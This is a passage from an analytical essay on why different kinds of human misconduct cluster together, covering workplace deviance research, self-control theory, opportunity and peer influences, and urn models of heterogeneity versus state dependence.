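Supporters of the externalizing spectrum answer with evidence that doesn't depend on model fit. *Validity and utility of hierarchical taxonomy of psychopathology*, a review, argues that externalizing problems also have similar childhood histories, environmental risks, cognitive and neural abnormalities, and responses to treatment, and that these similarities follow the same structure as the problems themselves. Krueger and South (2009), in *Externalizing disorders*, used this kind of evidence to consider whether psychiatric diagnostic manuals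 should group the disorders together.

These similarities make it unlikely that the broad factor is only a product of the statistical method. They are weaker evidence for a single cause, because they could also arise if one behavior led to another. If a difficult childhood led people to drink, and drinking led them to fight, a difficult childhood would predict both drinking and fighting. *Machine learning approaches for parsing comorbidity/heterogeneity in antisociality and substance use disorders* describes HiTOP's dimensions as testable hypotheses that researchers should revise as evidence comes in, which seems the right way to treat the broad factor.

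### Misconduct at work

Organizational psychologists study theft and harassment at work, as well as much milder behavior such as coming in late. They call all of this workplace deviance or counterproductive work behavior, and define it as voluntary conduct that breaks an organization's important norms and threatens the organization or its members.

Robinson and Bennett (1995), in *A Typology of Deviant Workplace Behaviors*, mapped these acts with multidimensional scaling, a method researchers also used for students' health risks. The map had two dimensions, which together give four categories. One dimension runs from minor to serious acts, and the other from acts that harm the organization to acts that harm people in it.

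| | Harms the organization | Harms other people |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Production deviance, such as leaving early | Political deviance, such as gossiping about a colleague |
| Serious | Property deviance, such as stealing from the employer | Personal aggression, such as verbal abuse |

The map shows which acts people judge to be alike, but not whether the same employees commit them. Gruys and Sackett (2003), in *Investigating the dimensionality of counterproductive work behavior*, therefore also asked 343 university alumni about their own behavior. The questions covered eleven kinds of misconduct, including theft, poor attendance, unsafe behavior and drug use, and people who reported more of one generally reported more of the others.

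Bennett and Robinson (2000), in *Development of a measure of workplace deviance*, measured deviance with two questionnaire scales, one with 12 questions about deviance toward the organization and one with 7 about deviance toward individuals. A two-factor model fit the answers acceptably.

The two scales still overlap a lot. Berry, Ones and Sackett (2007), in *Interpersonal deviance, organizational deviance, and their common correlates*, combined earlier studies and estimated the correlation between the two kinds of deviance at 0.62, after correcting for measurement error. If a single factor explains this correlation and affects both kinds equally, it accounts for 62% of the variation in each. But one factor can always explain a single correlation, so this estimate can't show whether the factor exists.

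Individual acts correlate much less strongly than the totals. The reliabilities of Bennett and Robinson's scales, 0.81 and 0.78, imply that two acts against the organization correlate at about 0.26 on average, and two acts against colleagues at about 0.34. Combined with the 0.62, they imply that an act against the organization and an act against a colleague correlate at only about 0.18. If 20% of employees take overlong breaks, 20% insult colleagues, and the two acts correlate at 0.18, then 34% of those who take long breaks also insult colleagues, compared with 16% of the rest. Adding up many acts makes the general tendency easier to see because influences specific to each act partly cancel out.

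Berry and his coauthors concluded that the two kinds of deviance are separable because they are related to different traits. Disagreeable people are especially likely to mistreat colleagues, while people who lack conscientiousness are especially likely to harm the organization. Both kinds were only weakly or moderately related to whether employees felt fairly treated, and hardly related to demographic characteristics.

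Marcus and colleagues (2016), in *The Structure of Counterproductive Work Behavior*, tested for a general factor more directly. They combined correlations among five kinds of misconduct from earlier research and found that a general factor explained them. But when they surveyed 1,237 employees and compared several models, the best one had no general factor at the top. It classified each act as one of eleven kinds, such as theft or absenteeism, and by whether it mainly harmed the organization, other people or the employee.

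Marcus and his coauthors still conclude that there is a general factor, with a complicated set of narrower factors below it. That is a reasonable reading of the two studies together, but the survey supports it less than the combined correlations do. A model without a general factor can still have correlated narrower factors, so the survey doesn't show that the kinds of misconduct are unrelated.

Researchers also disagree about what a total score means. In a reflective measure, the acts are signs of an underlying tendency, so they should correlate. In a formative measure, the acts add up to the total but need not correlate. A general factor makes sense only in a reflective measure. Robinson and Bennett (2024) write in *JMI Revisionist History of Workplace Deviance* that they perhaps should have made their scale reflective rather than formative, and based their typology on theory rather than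 data.

### Does self-report exaggerate the overlap?

Most of this evidence comes from employees who describe their own behavior, usually by rating how often they did each thing in the past year. Some people admit misconduct more readily than others, and their candor raises all their scores. If two kinds of misconduct really correlate at 0.40, and differences in candor account for 20% of the variation in each score, the scores will correlate at 0.52.

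Candor probably doesn't explain the whole overlap. With reliabilities like Bennett and Robinson's, a corrected correlation of 0.62 means that the uncorrected scores correlate at about 0.49. If the two kinds of misconduct were unrelated, candor would have to account for about half of the variation in both sets of scores to produce that correlation.

Ratings by supervisors and coworkers provide a partial check on employees' own reports. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Berry and two other colleagues found that the two sources agreed moderately to strongly, and that employees reported more misconduct than others reported about them. But ratings by others can also exaggerate the overlap, because a supervisor who dislikes someone may rate him badly on everything. Coworkers may also see insults but miss theft.

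Police and court records give research on crime a better check, because they don't depend on what people admit. The Swedish convictions and Austrian charges also show different offenses going together.

### Which general factor is stronger?

We can't tell from the correlations alone whether the general factor is stronger in workplace deviance or in other antisocial behavior, because the samples differ. Scores for the two kinds of workplace deviance correlate at 0.49, close to the average correlations among the problem behaviors of American high school students (0.42 for boys and 0.48 for girls). Krueger and colleagues chose adults to cover a wide range of externalizing, which raises the correlations in their sample. Workplace samples leave out people who are in prison, have been fired or were never hired, which probably lowers the correlations.

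The externalizing factor has better support from evidence other than questionnaires, including diagnoses, childhood histories and responses to treatment. Workplace researchers have plenty of data but less of this kind. *A Meta-Analysis of Interpersonal and Organizational Workplace Deviance Research* covers 235 samples with 66,990 people. Judging from its counts, 127 of the samples measured both kinds of deviance. But more questionnaires of the same type won't show whether the two kinds of deviance overlap because of a lasting tendency or because of the way people answer.

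The strength of a general factor also depends on which acts researchers ask about, and forms of misconduct at work keep changing. *Exploring new technology-based employee deviant work behaviors* (Blau and Stephens, 2025) proposes a new measure of technology-based misconduct for remote, hybrid and in-person employees. If a questionnaire added ten ways of wasting time online, its general factor would probably reflect time-wasting more than theft or aggression, even if nobody's behavior had changed.

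## Does low self-control explain why offenses go together?

Low self-control is linked to almost every kind of misconduct researchers have studied, so it probably explains part of why offenses go together. By a rough calculation, though, it accounts for less than half of the clustering.

The larger claim, that low self-control is the main cause of all crime, comes from Gottfredson and Hirschi's *A General Theory of Crime* (1990). They begin by describing the typical crime, which they see as quick and easy, with little planning and an immediate, usually small gain. Someone who snatches a purse has the money within seconds, while consequences such as arrest come later, if at all. Gottfredson and Hirschi see no need to explain why people want easy money or excitement, since nearly everyone does. They argue that self-control, the capacity to forgo an immediate gain because of its later consequences,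 holds most people back.

People differ in self-control from childhood. According to the theory, parents instill it by supervising and correcting their children, and the differences between children become stable by about age eight to ten. Self-control may keep growing after that, but a child who has less of it than his classmates will still have less than his peers as an adult.

The kind of crime a person with low self-control commits depends on opportunity, which might be an unlocked car one week and an insult in a bar the next. Someone who rarely resists temptation should therefore build up a mixed record. The same person should also smoke, have accidents, and lose or leave jobs, because smoking, careless driving and quitting after a quarrel, like crime, bring quick satisfaction and later harm.

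The theory leaves little room for specialists. In a passage that DeLisi and colleagues quote, Gottfredson and Hirschi write that "no credible evidence of specialization has been reported." They accept that a label such as "robber" may fit someone's past but, as Eker and Mus explain, they deny that it predicts his next crime. Taken literally, that denial is wrong, because offenders in Philadelphia, Canada and Austria repeated the same kind of crime more often than chance would predict. The theory can allow for some repetition if a person's opportunities stay the same. For example, a man who works in a warehouse can steal from it every week.

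### Measuring self-control

The most common measure of low self-control is a 24-item questionnaire from Grasmick, Tittle and colleagues (1993), in *Testing the core empirical implications of Gottfredson and Hirschi's general theory of crime*. It has four items on each of six traits: impulsivity, a preference for simple tasks, risk seeking, a preference for physical activity, self-centeredness and a quick temper.

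Gottfredson and Hirschi treat self-control as a single trait, but the evidence for this is mixed. Judging from figures in Walters (2015), *Are Behavioral Measures of Self-Control and the Grasmick Self-Control Scale ...*, the strongest dimension accounted for 19% of the variation in the original answers and the next strongest for 10%. Levander and Torstensson Levander (2024), in *Self-control in criminology*, gave 18-year-olds in Malmö, Sweden, the Grasmick items together with other questions about self-regulation and found four dimensions, two resembling attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and two concerning aggression.

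Gottfredson and Hirschi prefer behavioral measures, such as smoking, drinking, reckless driving and skipping work, because low self-control can distort people's answers to questionnaires. In 2004, Hirschi proposed another measure, based on how many consequences of an act people consider and how much those consequences matter to them.

Behavioral measures make the theory more vulnerable to an objection that the criminologist Ronald Akers raised in 1991. If drinking and crime are both signs of low self-control, then explaining crime by low self-control amounts to saying that "low self-control causes low self-control." Hirschi and Gottfredson took this almost as a compliment, since it showed that their idea of the offender followed from their idea of crime. Walters finds the reply inadequate, because nobody can test a claim that is true by definition.

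Researchers can leave crime out of the measure of self-control, but this only partly solves the problem. If people who drink heavily and run up debts also steal, that is one more example of bad behaviors going together, and it doesn't explain why they do.

Walters looked at 13 samples of people who had completed the Grasmick questionnaire, a behavioral or consequences measure of self-control, and questions about crime. If the questionnaire and the other measure both capture self-control, they should correlate with each other more strongly than either does with crime. But their average correlation with each other was 0.24, barely above the 0.22 that each had with crime. Walters considers four explanations: the theory is circular, the measures capture different things, self-control is several traits, or people report their own behavior poorly. His data aren't enough to tell which is right.

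### The Dunedin children

The circularity objection has less force when other people rate a child's self-control years before any conviction. Moffitt, Arseneault and colleagues (2011), in *A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety*, used such ratings for 1,037 children born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Parents, teachers, observers and the children themselves gave the ratings when the children were between 3 and 11. The ratings included whether a child was restless, acted before thinking or had difficulty waiting his turn, according to Duke University's fact sheet of the same title (2011).

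The researchers followed the children to age 32 and searched court records in New Zealand and Australia. In *Comments on "Crime and the Family"*, Moffitt and Ross (2011) compare the fifth of the children with the most self-control to the fifth with the least.

| Outcome by age 32 | Most self-control | Least self-control |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal conviction | 13% | 43% |
| Dependence on several substances | 3% | 10% |
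| Several health problems | 11% | 27% |
| Low-status job | 24% | 46% |

Self-control still predicted convictions, substance dependence and health after the researchers accounted for IQ and the parents' social class. Some circularity may remain, since a teacher who has seen a child hit others may be more likely to say he acts before thinking. But restlessness at age five is not a crime, and the theory's claims about what restlessness predicts could have proved false.

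Families differ in many ways besides class, so the researchers also studied 504 pairs of same-sex fraternal twins in Britain. The twin with less self-control at age five was more likely to have started smoking, to do badly at school and to behave antisocially by age 12. Each pair grew up in the same home, so the home alone can't explain these differences, but genetic differences could, because fraternal twins share only about half of the genes that vary between people.

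Two other British studies tested the theory's predictions about smoking and unstable work. Daly, Egan and colleagues (2016), in *Childhood Self-Control Predicts Smoking Throughout Life*, used teachers' ratings of 21,132 children and found that those with less self-control were more likely to smoke throughout life. The link with work is weaker and shrinks with age. *Childhood Self-Control and Unemployment Throughout the Life Span* reports that one standard deviation more self-control in childhood lowered the probability of unemployment by 2.6 percentage points at age 23, but only 0.8 points at age 50.

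### How strong is the link?

Meta-analyses better estimate the link's average strength because they combine the results of many studies. Travis Pratt and Francis Cullen published the first large meta-analysis of this theory in 2000. They combined 21 studies of 49,727 people and found a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 between low self-control and crime or similar behavior. The link was weaker in longitudinal studies, which measure self-control first and misconduct later, although the theory predicts no difference. Factors from social learning theory, which holds that people learn crime from others, still helped predict misconduct after the researchers accounted for self-control.

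In 2012, Stok, Baumeister and three coauthors combined 102 studies of self-control and many kinds of behavior. The correlations with deviance were between 0.15 and 0.25.

Vazsonyi, Mikuška and Kelley (2017), in *It's Time*, analyzed 99 studies published between 2000 and 2010. They found an average correlation of 0.415 between self-control and deviance when studies measured both at the same time, and 0.345 when studies measured deviance an average of about six years later. The difference could be due to chance, which fits the theory better than Pratt and Cullen's result did.

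These figures are higher than the earlier ones partly because Vazsonyi and colleagues corrected them for unreliable measurement. They describe the results as upper limits. Given the typical reliability of the questionnaires, the uncorrected correlations would be about 0.3 and 0.25, so the two meta-analyses agree fairly well.

A common objection is that self-control leaves most of the variation in deviance unexplained. A correlation of 0.415 corresponds to 17% of that variation, and a correlation of 0.3 to only 9%. Defenders can reply that few other traits do better, since Pratt and Cullen ranked self-control among the strongest known correlates of crime.

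Both sides can find support in the Dunedin figures. Children in the bottom fifth for self-control were more than three times as likely as those in the top fifth to have a conviction by age 32. But 57% of the bottom fifth had no conviction by then. Since 24% of the whole group had one, the bottom fifth accounted for only about 36% of those convicted.

### How much of the clustering does it explain?

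Self-control could predict every kind of misconduct and still explain little of the overlap between them. If it were the only reason two behaviors went together, their correlation with each other would be the product of their correlations with self-control, as in Donovan and Jessor's factor model. If each behavior's correlation with self-control is 0.415, the product is 0.17.

The problem behaviors of American high school boys correlated at 0.42 on average, so low self-control would account for about two-fifths of that correlation. If self-control correlates with each behavior at the uncorrected 0.3, it would account for 0.09 of the 0.42, or about a fifth. To explain all of the overlap, self-control would have to correlate with each behavior at about 0.65.

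This estimate is crude because the figures come from different samples. The true share could also be higher if the questionnaires miss part of what Gottfredson and Hirschi mean by self-control, because the correction for unreliability adjusts only for random error in the answers.

The theory also predicts that self-control matters about equally for every kind of misconduct. The table shows Vazsonyi and colleagues' averages for seven kinds, with the range in which each true average probably lies.

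| Kind of misconduct | Results combined | Average correlation | Probable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| General deviance | 37 | 0.44 | 0.38 to 0.49 |
| Physical violence | 25 | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.49 |
| Academic or workplace dishonesty | 10 | 0.41 | 0.25 to 0.54 |
| Online deviance, mostly piracy | 7 | 0.38 | 0.29 to 0.47 |
| Crime | 17 | 0.38 | 0.29 to 0.46 |
| Substance use | 28 | 0.37 | 0.31 to 0.42 |
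| Theft | 11 | 0.31 | 0.24 to 0.37 |

Vazsonyi and colleagues conclude that the links with low self-control differ somewhat. They find the strongest links for general deviance and violence, and the weakest for substance use and dishonesty. They base this on a second set of averages that gives much more weight to the largest studies, one of which had 85,301 adolescents. The averages in the table allow for real differences between studies, an approach Vazsonyi and colleagues consider more appropriate for their data. In the table, dishonesty is close to the top and most of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty.

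Theft has the weakest link with self-control, which is awkward for the theory because theft closely fits Gottfredson and Hirschi's description of a quick and easy gain. Offenders also differ in ways that the averages don't show. Benson and Moore, for instance, found that most white-collar offenders showed little of the wider deviance that the theory predicts.

### Self-control and varied records

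People with low self-control commit more offenses, and longer records are more varied even if nobody prefers one kind of offense to another. Suppose again that four kinds of offense make up 50, 20, 20 and 10% of all offenses, and that everyone draws from them at random. On average, someone with high self-control who commits two offenses will commit 1.7 different kinds, and someone with low self-control who commits ten will commit 3.4. A researcher who only counted kinds would conclude that low self-control makes people versatile, although both people choose their offenses in the same way.

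The theory doesn't need self-control to affect versatility except through how often people offend. If self-control determines how often people offend and opportunity determines which offenses they commit, then two people with the same number of offenses and the same opportunities should have equally varied records, whatever their self-control. Piquero, Moffitt and Wright (2007), in *Self-Control and Criminal Career Dimensions*, found that low self-control predicted both whether people offended and how often, which supports the first premise. In the study of at-risk young men, *Patterns and Correlates of Offender Versatility and Specialization Across a 23-Year Span*, the number of offenses was consistently linked to versatility in the group as a whole.

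Osgood and Schreck's model, which separates overall offending from a leaning toward violence, provides a more direct test. They examined several influences, including risk seeking, which is one of the six traits in the Grasmick questionnaire. If the theory is right, risk seeking should raise overall offending and have no effect on the leaning. Their results were weaker and less consistent for the leaning than for overall offending, which is roughly what the theory implies.

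However, low self-control doesn't explain why some teenagers keep choosing fights for years while others keep choosing theft. Gottfredson and Hirschi would have to attribute this to differences in opportunity that last just as long. Some of these differences may well last that long, but the theory gives no reason to expect them to.

### Can self-control change?

If self-control can change well after age ten, the theory is wrong about how people come to differ. But such changes would help test whether low self-control causes several kinds of misconduct, because if it does, they should all become less common in people whose self-control improves.

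The evidence on whether self-control is stable is divided. Vazsonyi and colleagues describe a study of more than 1,000 children who kept much the same rank order from preschool to fifth grade while their self-control grew. Gottfredson and Hirschi predict this, since they claim only that the ranking is stable. But another study that Vazsonyi and colleagues cite followed young people from age 10 to 25 and found instability, and a review of prevention programs found that training can improve self-control in childhood and adolescence. Parenting may also matter less than the theory implies, because a third study attributed 55 to 66% of the differences in self-control to heredity.

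The Dunedin children whose self-control improved did better as adults, in health, money and crime, than their early scores predicted. This suggests that self-control is not fixed in childhood and that several outcomes improve along with it. But part of the improvement may be measurement error, because a child whom adults rated too low at first would seem to improve later and would also do better than his early score predicted.

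Low self-control may also act partly through mistakes made in adolescence. According to Duke University, children with low self-control were more likely to start smoking, leave school without qualifications or have an unplanned baby as teenagers, and these mistakes accounted for part of their poorer adult outcomes. Those who avoided all three still did worse as adults than people who had had more self-control as children.

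The most suggestive evidence comes from American preschool programs for poor children in the 1960s. As Moffitt and Ross recount, the programs did not raise IQ permanently, but they reduced teenage pregnancy, dropping out of school, delinquency and absence from work. Economists have inferred that the programs taught self-discipline and perseverance. If so, changing one disposition in a child changed several kinds of behavior, an effect that correlations between offenses can't establish. But the programs may also have changed other things, such as how the children got on with their teachers, so self-control may not account for all of these effects.

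## Could opportunity, peers and situations produce the same pattern?

Opportunity, peers and situations could produce some of this pattern. A teenager who spends most evenings out with friends and without adults has more chances to steal, fight and take drugs, so he could build up a varied record without any general tendency toward misconduct. Researchers who follow the same people for years find that people's misconduct rises and falls with how they spend their time. The variety of a person's offenses also seems to depend on circumstances and companions, but people partly choose both, so the cause is hard to establish.

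Clustering can arise without any difference in traits. Among the hundred invented people, the risk-prone twenty had a 50% chance of each of two bad acts, and the other eighty had a 5% chance. The counts would be the same if all hundred had identical characters and the twenty had the higher chance because they lived near a park where teenagers gather at night. If the city closed the park, everyone would have a 5% chance of each act, and the clustering would disappear.

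### Unstructured socializing

In 1979, Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson argued that a theft or assault needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone who could prevent it. Their routine activity theory explains crime rates by the ordinary activities that bring these conditions together. In *Routine Activities and Individual Deviant Behavior* (1996), Osgood, Wilson and colleagues applied the theory to individuals and to victimless misconduct such as drug use. They assumed that most people will occasionally give in to temptation, so people who spend more time in tempting situations should misbehave more.

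They expected such situations to be most common in unstructured socializing, which is time with friends without a set activity or an authority figure present. Friends make misconduct easier and more rewarding, for instance by supplying drugs, keeping watch during a theft or admiring a fight. An authority figure would be likely to step in, and a planned activity would leave less time for misconduct. Personal bonds matter little in this explanation, because a teenager will find it more convenient to smoke marijuana when his father is out, whether or not he likes his father.

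The researchers used a national survey that more than 1,700 Americans answered up to five times between the ages of 18 and 26. They counted four activities as unstructured socializing: riding around in a car for fun, getting together with friends, going to parties, and spending evenings out.

The researchers compared each person only with himself, by subtracting his average over the years from each of his answers. They then tested whether he drank more than usual in years when he went to more parties than usual. A fixed trait with a constant effect can't produce such a link.

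| Behavior | Activities significantly linked to it (of 4) | Share of changes within people explained by the 4 activities | Share of the age trend explained by all activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 3 | 1.9% | 27% |
| Heavy drinking | 4 | 10.1% | 44% |
| Marijuana use | 4 | 4.6% | 48% |
| Other illegal drug use | 3 | 1.8% | None |
| Dangerous driving | 2 | 0.6% | 41% |

Nineteen of the twenty links were positive. Dating, shopping, sports and volunteering were not associated with more misconduct, so leaving the house or seeing other people is not enough by itself to increase it.

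The age trends are a useful test because several behaviors change together. All four kinds of unstructured socializing fell steeply between 18 and 26, which seems to explain much of the fall in crime, heavy drinking, marijuana use and dangerous driving. The exact shares are uncertain. A second model, which corrected for errors in measuring the activities, explained 88% of the fall in crime instead of 27%, and more than the whole trend for the other four behaviors.

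Opportunity also helps explain why young people whose parents had more education reported somewhat more drinking, drug use and dangerous driving, a finding that theories about bad upbringing don't easily explain. They also went to more parties and spent more evenings out, which accounted for between 30% and 87% of the difference in drinking and drug use. Osgood and colleagues suggest that better-off families give their children more freedom and more time to socialize.

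But the four activities explain little of the overlap between behaviors, at least in changes from year to year. If they explain 1.9% of the changes in crime and 10.1% of those in heavy drinking, they could produce a correlation of at most about 0.04 between the two (the square root of 0.019 × 0.101). The maximum for heavy drinking and marijuana use is about 0.07. Measurement error lowers these figures, and lasting differences in how people spend their evenings may matter more than changes.

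The study also doesn't measure how varied each person's offenses were. Its crime scale combines three questions about violence with seven about property crime, so the results can't show whether the same evenings out lead to both theft and fighting.

### Marriage, work and drug use

McGloin and colleagues used the Nebraska prisoners' accounts of their offenses to study whether the variety of a man's crimes changed with his circumstances at the time, such as whether he was married, working or using drugs. The men specialized more when they were married or under community supervision, and committed more kinds of crime in periods when they used drugs or alcohol.

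The researchers suggest that marriage and supervision limit whom a man meets, and therefore the kinds of crime open to him, while drinking and drug use widen his circle. Other explanations are possible. For example, a man who starts using drugs may sell them to pay for his own supply, which adds a new kind of crime to his record without changing whom he knows.

The analysis used the diversity index to measure variety in the men's offenses. Circumstances such as marriage also affected how often the men offended, so a married man could look more specialized only because he committed fewer crimes. The analysis accounted for the number of offenses, which should remove much of this bias, though perhaps not all of it.

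Lasting differences between the men also mattered, since some had more varied records than others whatever their circumstances. The study therefore supports opportunity as one cause of versatility, but not as a replacement for a trait.

### Friends and accomplices

A person could also be versatile because he has several groups of friends and commits a different kind of crime with each. The criminologist Mark Warr found in 1996 that offenders rarely committed different kinds of crime with the same group, and that versatile offenders moved between groups.

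McGloin and Piquero (2010), in *On the Relationship between Co-Offending Network Redundancy and Offending Versatility*, tested a version of this idea on 218 juvenile offenders in Philadelphia who had each committed at least two crimes with others. They used court records to identify who had offended together, and measured each network's density, the share of possible links between its members that exist. A boy who commits three crimes with the same six accomplices has a density of 1, because everyone in the network has offended with everyone else. If he commits each crime with a different partner, and those partners never offend together, only three of the six possible links exist and the density is 0.5.

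Juveniles with denser networks committed less varied crimes with others, even among those with the same number of accomplices. The link also held after the researchers accounted for how often the juveniles offended, but it was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in density was associated with a drop of at most about 0.05 in the diversity index, roughly a quarter of its standard deviation.

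When the researchers included crimes the juveniles committed alone, the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant. They suggest that accomplices may affect only what people do in groups. That is plausible, but the estimates are imprecise enough that the difference between them could be due to chance.

Heiler and colleagues similarly found in nationwide police data that specialists worked with accomplices in smaller, more tightly knit networks than generalists did. Neither study shows whether the network or the offending pattern came first. Someone who commits only burglaries may need only a few regular partners, while someone who tries many kinds of crime will meet more people. McGloin and Piquero think each probably influences the other.

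Research on friends usually adds up all kinds of delinquency. Warr pointed out that if a boy's friends steal and he smokes marijuana, this method counts them all as delinquent, although he hasn't copied anything they do. If friends influence each other, they should resemble each other in the kind of offense as well as the amount.

*Delinquent Peer Influence on Offending Versatility* (Thomas, 2015) applied Osgood and Schreck's model to two American surveys of adolescents, with 1,390 and 1,848 people. Adolescents whose friends specialized in violence, theft or substance use were more likely to specialize in the same thing. By the same reasoning, friends who commit many kinds of offenses should make a person versatile.

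The time adolescents spend with delinquent friends may matter as well as the example those friends set. In a 2016 conference paper, Hoeben, Osgood and colleagues reported that unstructured socializing with friends who steal, vandalize, fight or use drugs raised an adolescent's risk of doing similar things. The results were less clear for friends' attitudes to rule-breaking and friends' taste for risk.

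If friends provide much of the variety in adolescents' offending, adolescents without friends should specialize more. Thomas (2016), in *On the Relationship Between Peer Isolation and Offending Specialization*, found that they did in the National Youth Survey, which questioned the same young Americans repeatedly. The variety of their offending also changed after they became isolated or stopped being isolated.

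### When the setting changes but the person does not

In his situational action theory, the criminologist Per-Olof Wikström treats crime as breaking a moral rule and asks why someone sees it as an option at a particular moment. His explanation combines the person's moral beliefs and capacity for self-control with the setting's temptations and provocations, the rules people there follow, and the chance that someone will enforce them. Someone who firmly believes that stealing is wrong may pass an unlocked bicycle without thinking of taking it, while someone who doesn't may take it if nobody is watching.

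Under this theory, a varied record would require both a person whose beliefs permit several kinds of crime and settings that offer opportunities for them. Research on unstructured socializing gives the theory some support. *Do Moral Emotions Interact with Self-Control and Unstructured Socializing* describes a study by Gerstner and Oberwittler in which such socializing was more strongly related to rule-breaking among adolescents with weak moral beliefs and low self-control than among those with strong beliefs and high self-control.

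To compare the explanations, suppose the twenty people with a 50% chance of each bad act are the ones who go out every night. They then start staying home, and twenty of the other eighty go out in their place. Nobody's character changes. The table shows each person's chance of each act afterward under each explanation, assuming that explanation is the whole truth.

| Explanation | The twenty who now stay home | The twenty who now go out |
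|---|---|---|
| Only a lasting trait matters | 50% | 5% |
| Only the setting matters | 5% | 50% |
| An act needs both the trait and the setting | 5% | 5% |

The studies that follow people over time are evidence against the first row, because changes in evenings out, marriage and isolation accompanied changes in misconduct or its variety. These studies don't refute Gottfredson and Hirschi, who also think that opportunity determines which crimes a person with low self-control commits. The second row is too simple, since lasting differences between the Nebraska prisoners also mattered. The third row is probably closest, though it is cruder than Wikström's theory, in which both propensities and settings differ by degree.

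### Choosing friends and settings

Unlike people in the imagined exchange, real people are not assigned to a new setting. Someone may go to a party because he wants to smoke marijuana there. Osgood and colleagues tried to limit this problem by excluding activities such as going to bars. They also argue that few people go to parties to steal or commit assault, but they accept that the objection could apply to marijuana.

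Comparing people with themselves at different times controls only for factors that stay constant. A man who decides to settle down may marry, see less of his old friends and give up most kinds of crime, all because of that decision. In the study of the Nebraska prisoners, the drop in crime would then look like an effect of marriage, even though it would have happened anyway.

When studies compare different people, genes or family background could explain why teenagers who spend more unstructured time with peers offend more. Meldrum and Barnes (2017), in *Unstructured socializing with peers and delinquent behavior*, note that earlier research had not ruled this out. Osgood's comparison of the same people over time does rule it out if the effects of genes and family background are constant, but not if they change with age, such as when a genetic influence is strong at 18 and weak at 25.

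The evidence on whether delinquents choose each other is mixed. *The Short-Term Dynamics of Peers and Delinquent Behavior* followed a network of ninth-graders at two-week intervals and found that offending had no significant effect on who made or ended friendships. McGloin and Piquero cite research suggesting that young offenders in Stockholm mostly offend with people they meet in daily life rather than deliberately searching for partners. But a few weeks is a short time to observe changes in friendships, and whom people meet in daily life depends partly on earlier choices, such as leaving school.

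If friends influence each other, their behavior should change together. Pheasant, in *Integrating Offending Versatility into the Balance Perspective of Peer Influence*, found that adolescents became more like their best friend in how varied their offending was. Some of this change may have occurred regardless of the friend, because someone whose offenses were unusually varied in one survey will probably report less variety in the next. *The Longitudinal Role of Self-Concept Clarity and Best Friend Delinquency* found that adolescents and their best friends had similar average levels of delinquency but that their changes over time were unrelated. We would expect this if similar people became friends and then had little effect on each other, although several earlier studies found that friends' changes were linked.

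Settings may also change the people who spend time in them. Osgood's explanation implies that the risk ends when the evening does, but *Beyond the Situation* (2024) reports that hanging out with peers is associated with a more short-term mindset later. If the evenings cause that change, a teenager who goes out every night for a year may keep some of the added risk even when he is not out with friends.

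## Does one kind of misconduct lead to another, or do both have the same cause?

One kind of misconduct probably does lead to another to some extent, but the evidence for a common cause is stronger. Studies that follow offenders for years have produced conflicting results on whether an offense in itself makes later offending more likely. Drug researchers have done the most to test whether one behavior leads to a different one. They attribute much of the overlap in the use of different drugs to a common liability, although twin comparisons and animal experiments suggest that using one drug can also make using another more likely or more rewarding.

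Criminologists call the two explanations population heterogeneity (lasting differences between people) and state dependence (an effect of past crimes on later ones). In *Population Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Nagin and Paternoster (2000) point out that a lasting trait such as impulsivity may also lead to unemployment, drug addiction or an unstable marriage, which would then be correlated with crime without causing it. Under state dependence, they write, crime leads to more crime by "eroding constraints and strengthening incentives to crime." For example, a thief may be less afraid to steal again if he gets away with it, or may need the money if he loses his job over it.

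Heiler and colleagues add that lasting differences between people should mostly produce generalists, while state dependence should often produce specialists, because people learn a particular kind of crime or pick it up from others. Whether state dependence produces specialists depends on what the first crime changes. A burglar who has learned to open locks will be better at burglary but no more inclined to assault anyone. If burglary has weakened his respect for the law in general, he may be more likely to commit both crimes. Only a general change like this would make one kind of misconduct lead to another.

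### Drawing balls from an urn

Suppose everyone has an urn with one red and one black ball. Each year, a person draws a ball at random and commits a crime if it is red. He then returns the ball and adds another of the same color. His chance of committing a crime is 1/2 in the first year. If he draws red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so his chance rises to 2/3. If he draws black, it falls to 1/3. Everyone in this population starts out the same, and state dependence produces all the differences between them.

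In a hypothetical population, each person has a fixed chance of committing a crime each year, and these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Half of the people commit a crime in the first year. Someone with a 90% chance is nine times as likely to be among them as someone with a 10% chance, so the group is mostly people with high chances. Their average chance is 2/3, which is the average of everyone's squared chances (1/3) divided by the average chance (1/2). Two-thirds of them will therefore commit a crime the next year too, even though committing the first crime didn't change anyone's chance.

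Longer records don't help. Among 1,200 people followed for three years, both populations should have about 300 people with a crime in every year, 300 with crimes in two years, 300 with a crime in one year and 300 with none. The order of the years is no help either, because in both populations each of the three ways to have crimes in exactly two years accounts for 100 people. In general, the chance of any particular record with k crimes in n years is

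k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!

in both populations, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, and 0! is 1. A researcher who had the complete record of every person could not tell which population he was looking at.

An intervention would distinguish the two populations, as it would with the hundred invented people. If a program made everyone draw black in the first year, the chance of a crime in the second year would fall to 1/3 in the population with changing urns but stay at 1/2 in the population with fixed chances.

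Records alone can sometimes be enough to tell the two explanations apart if state dependence works differently. The economist James Heckman made the problem well known outside criminology. His *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) uses four kinds of urn to explain why people who have been unemployed are more likely than others to be unemployed later, and why people who have had a job are more likely to have one later. The table applies his urns to crime.

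| Urns | Do past crimes predict later ones? | Would preventing a crime affect later ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same urn, and it never changes | No | No |
| People have different urns, which never change | Yes | No |
| Everyone starts with the same urn, and drawing red adds red balls | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone starts with the same urn, and some balls are replaced at random each year | Yes, especially recent ones | No |

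In Heckman's version of state dependence, drawing a black ball (committing no crime) leaves the urn unchanged. If the urn starts with one ball of each color and each red draw adds one red ball, the share of people who commit a crime rises from 50% in the first year to 58% in the second. If each person's chance of committing a crime were fixed, the share would stay at 50%. The order of events also matters in this version. Of 1,200 people, 300 would commit a crime only in the second year and 200 only in the first, whereas fixed chances would give equal numbers.

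These clues are hard to use with real offenders because offending rises through adolescence and then falls. If more people in a sample commit crimes at 16 than at 15, each crime may have made the next more likely, or everybody may have had more freedom at 16. To use them, a researcher has to know how offending would have changed with age if earlier crimes had no effect on later ones.

### Following the same people

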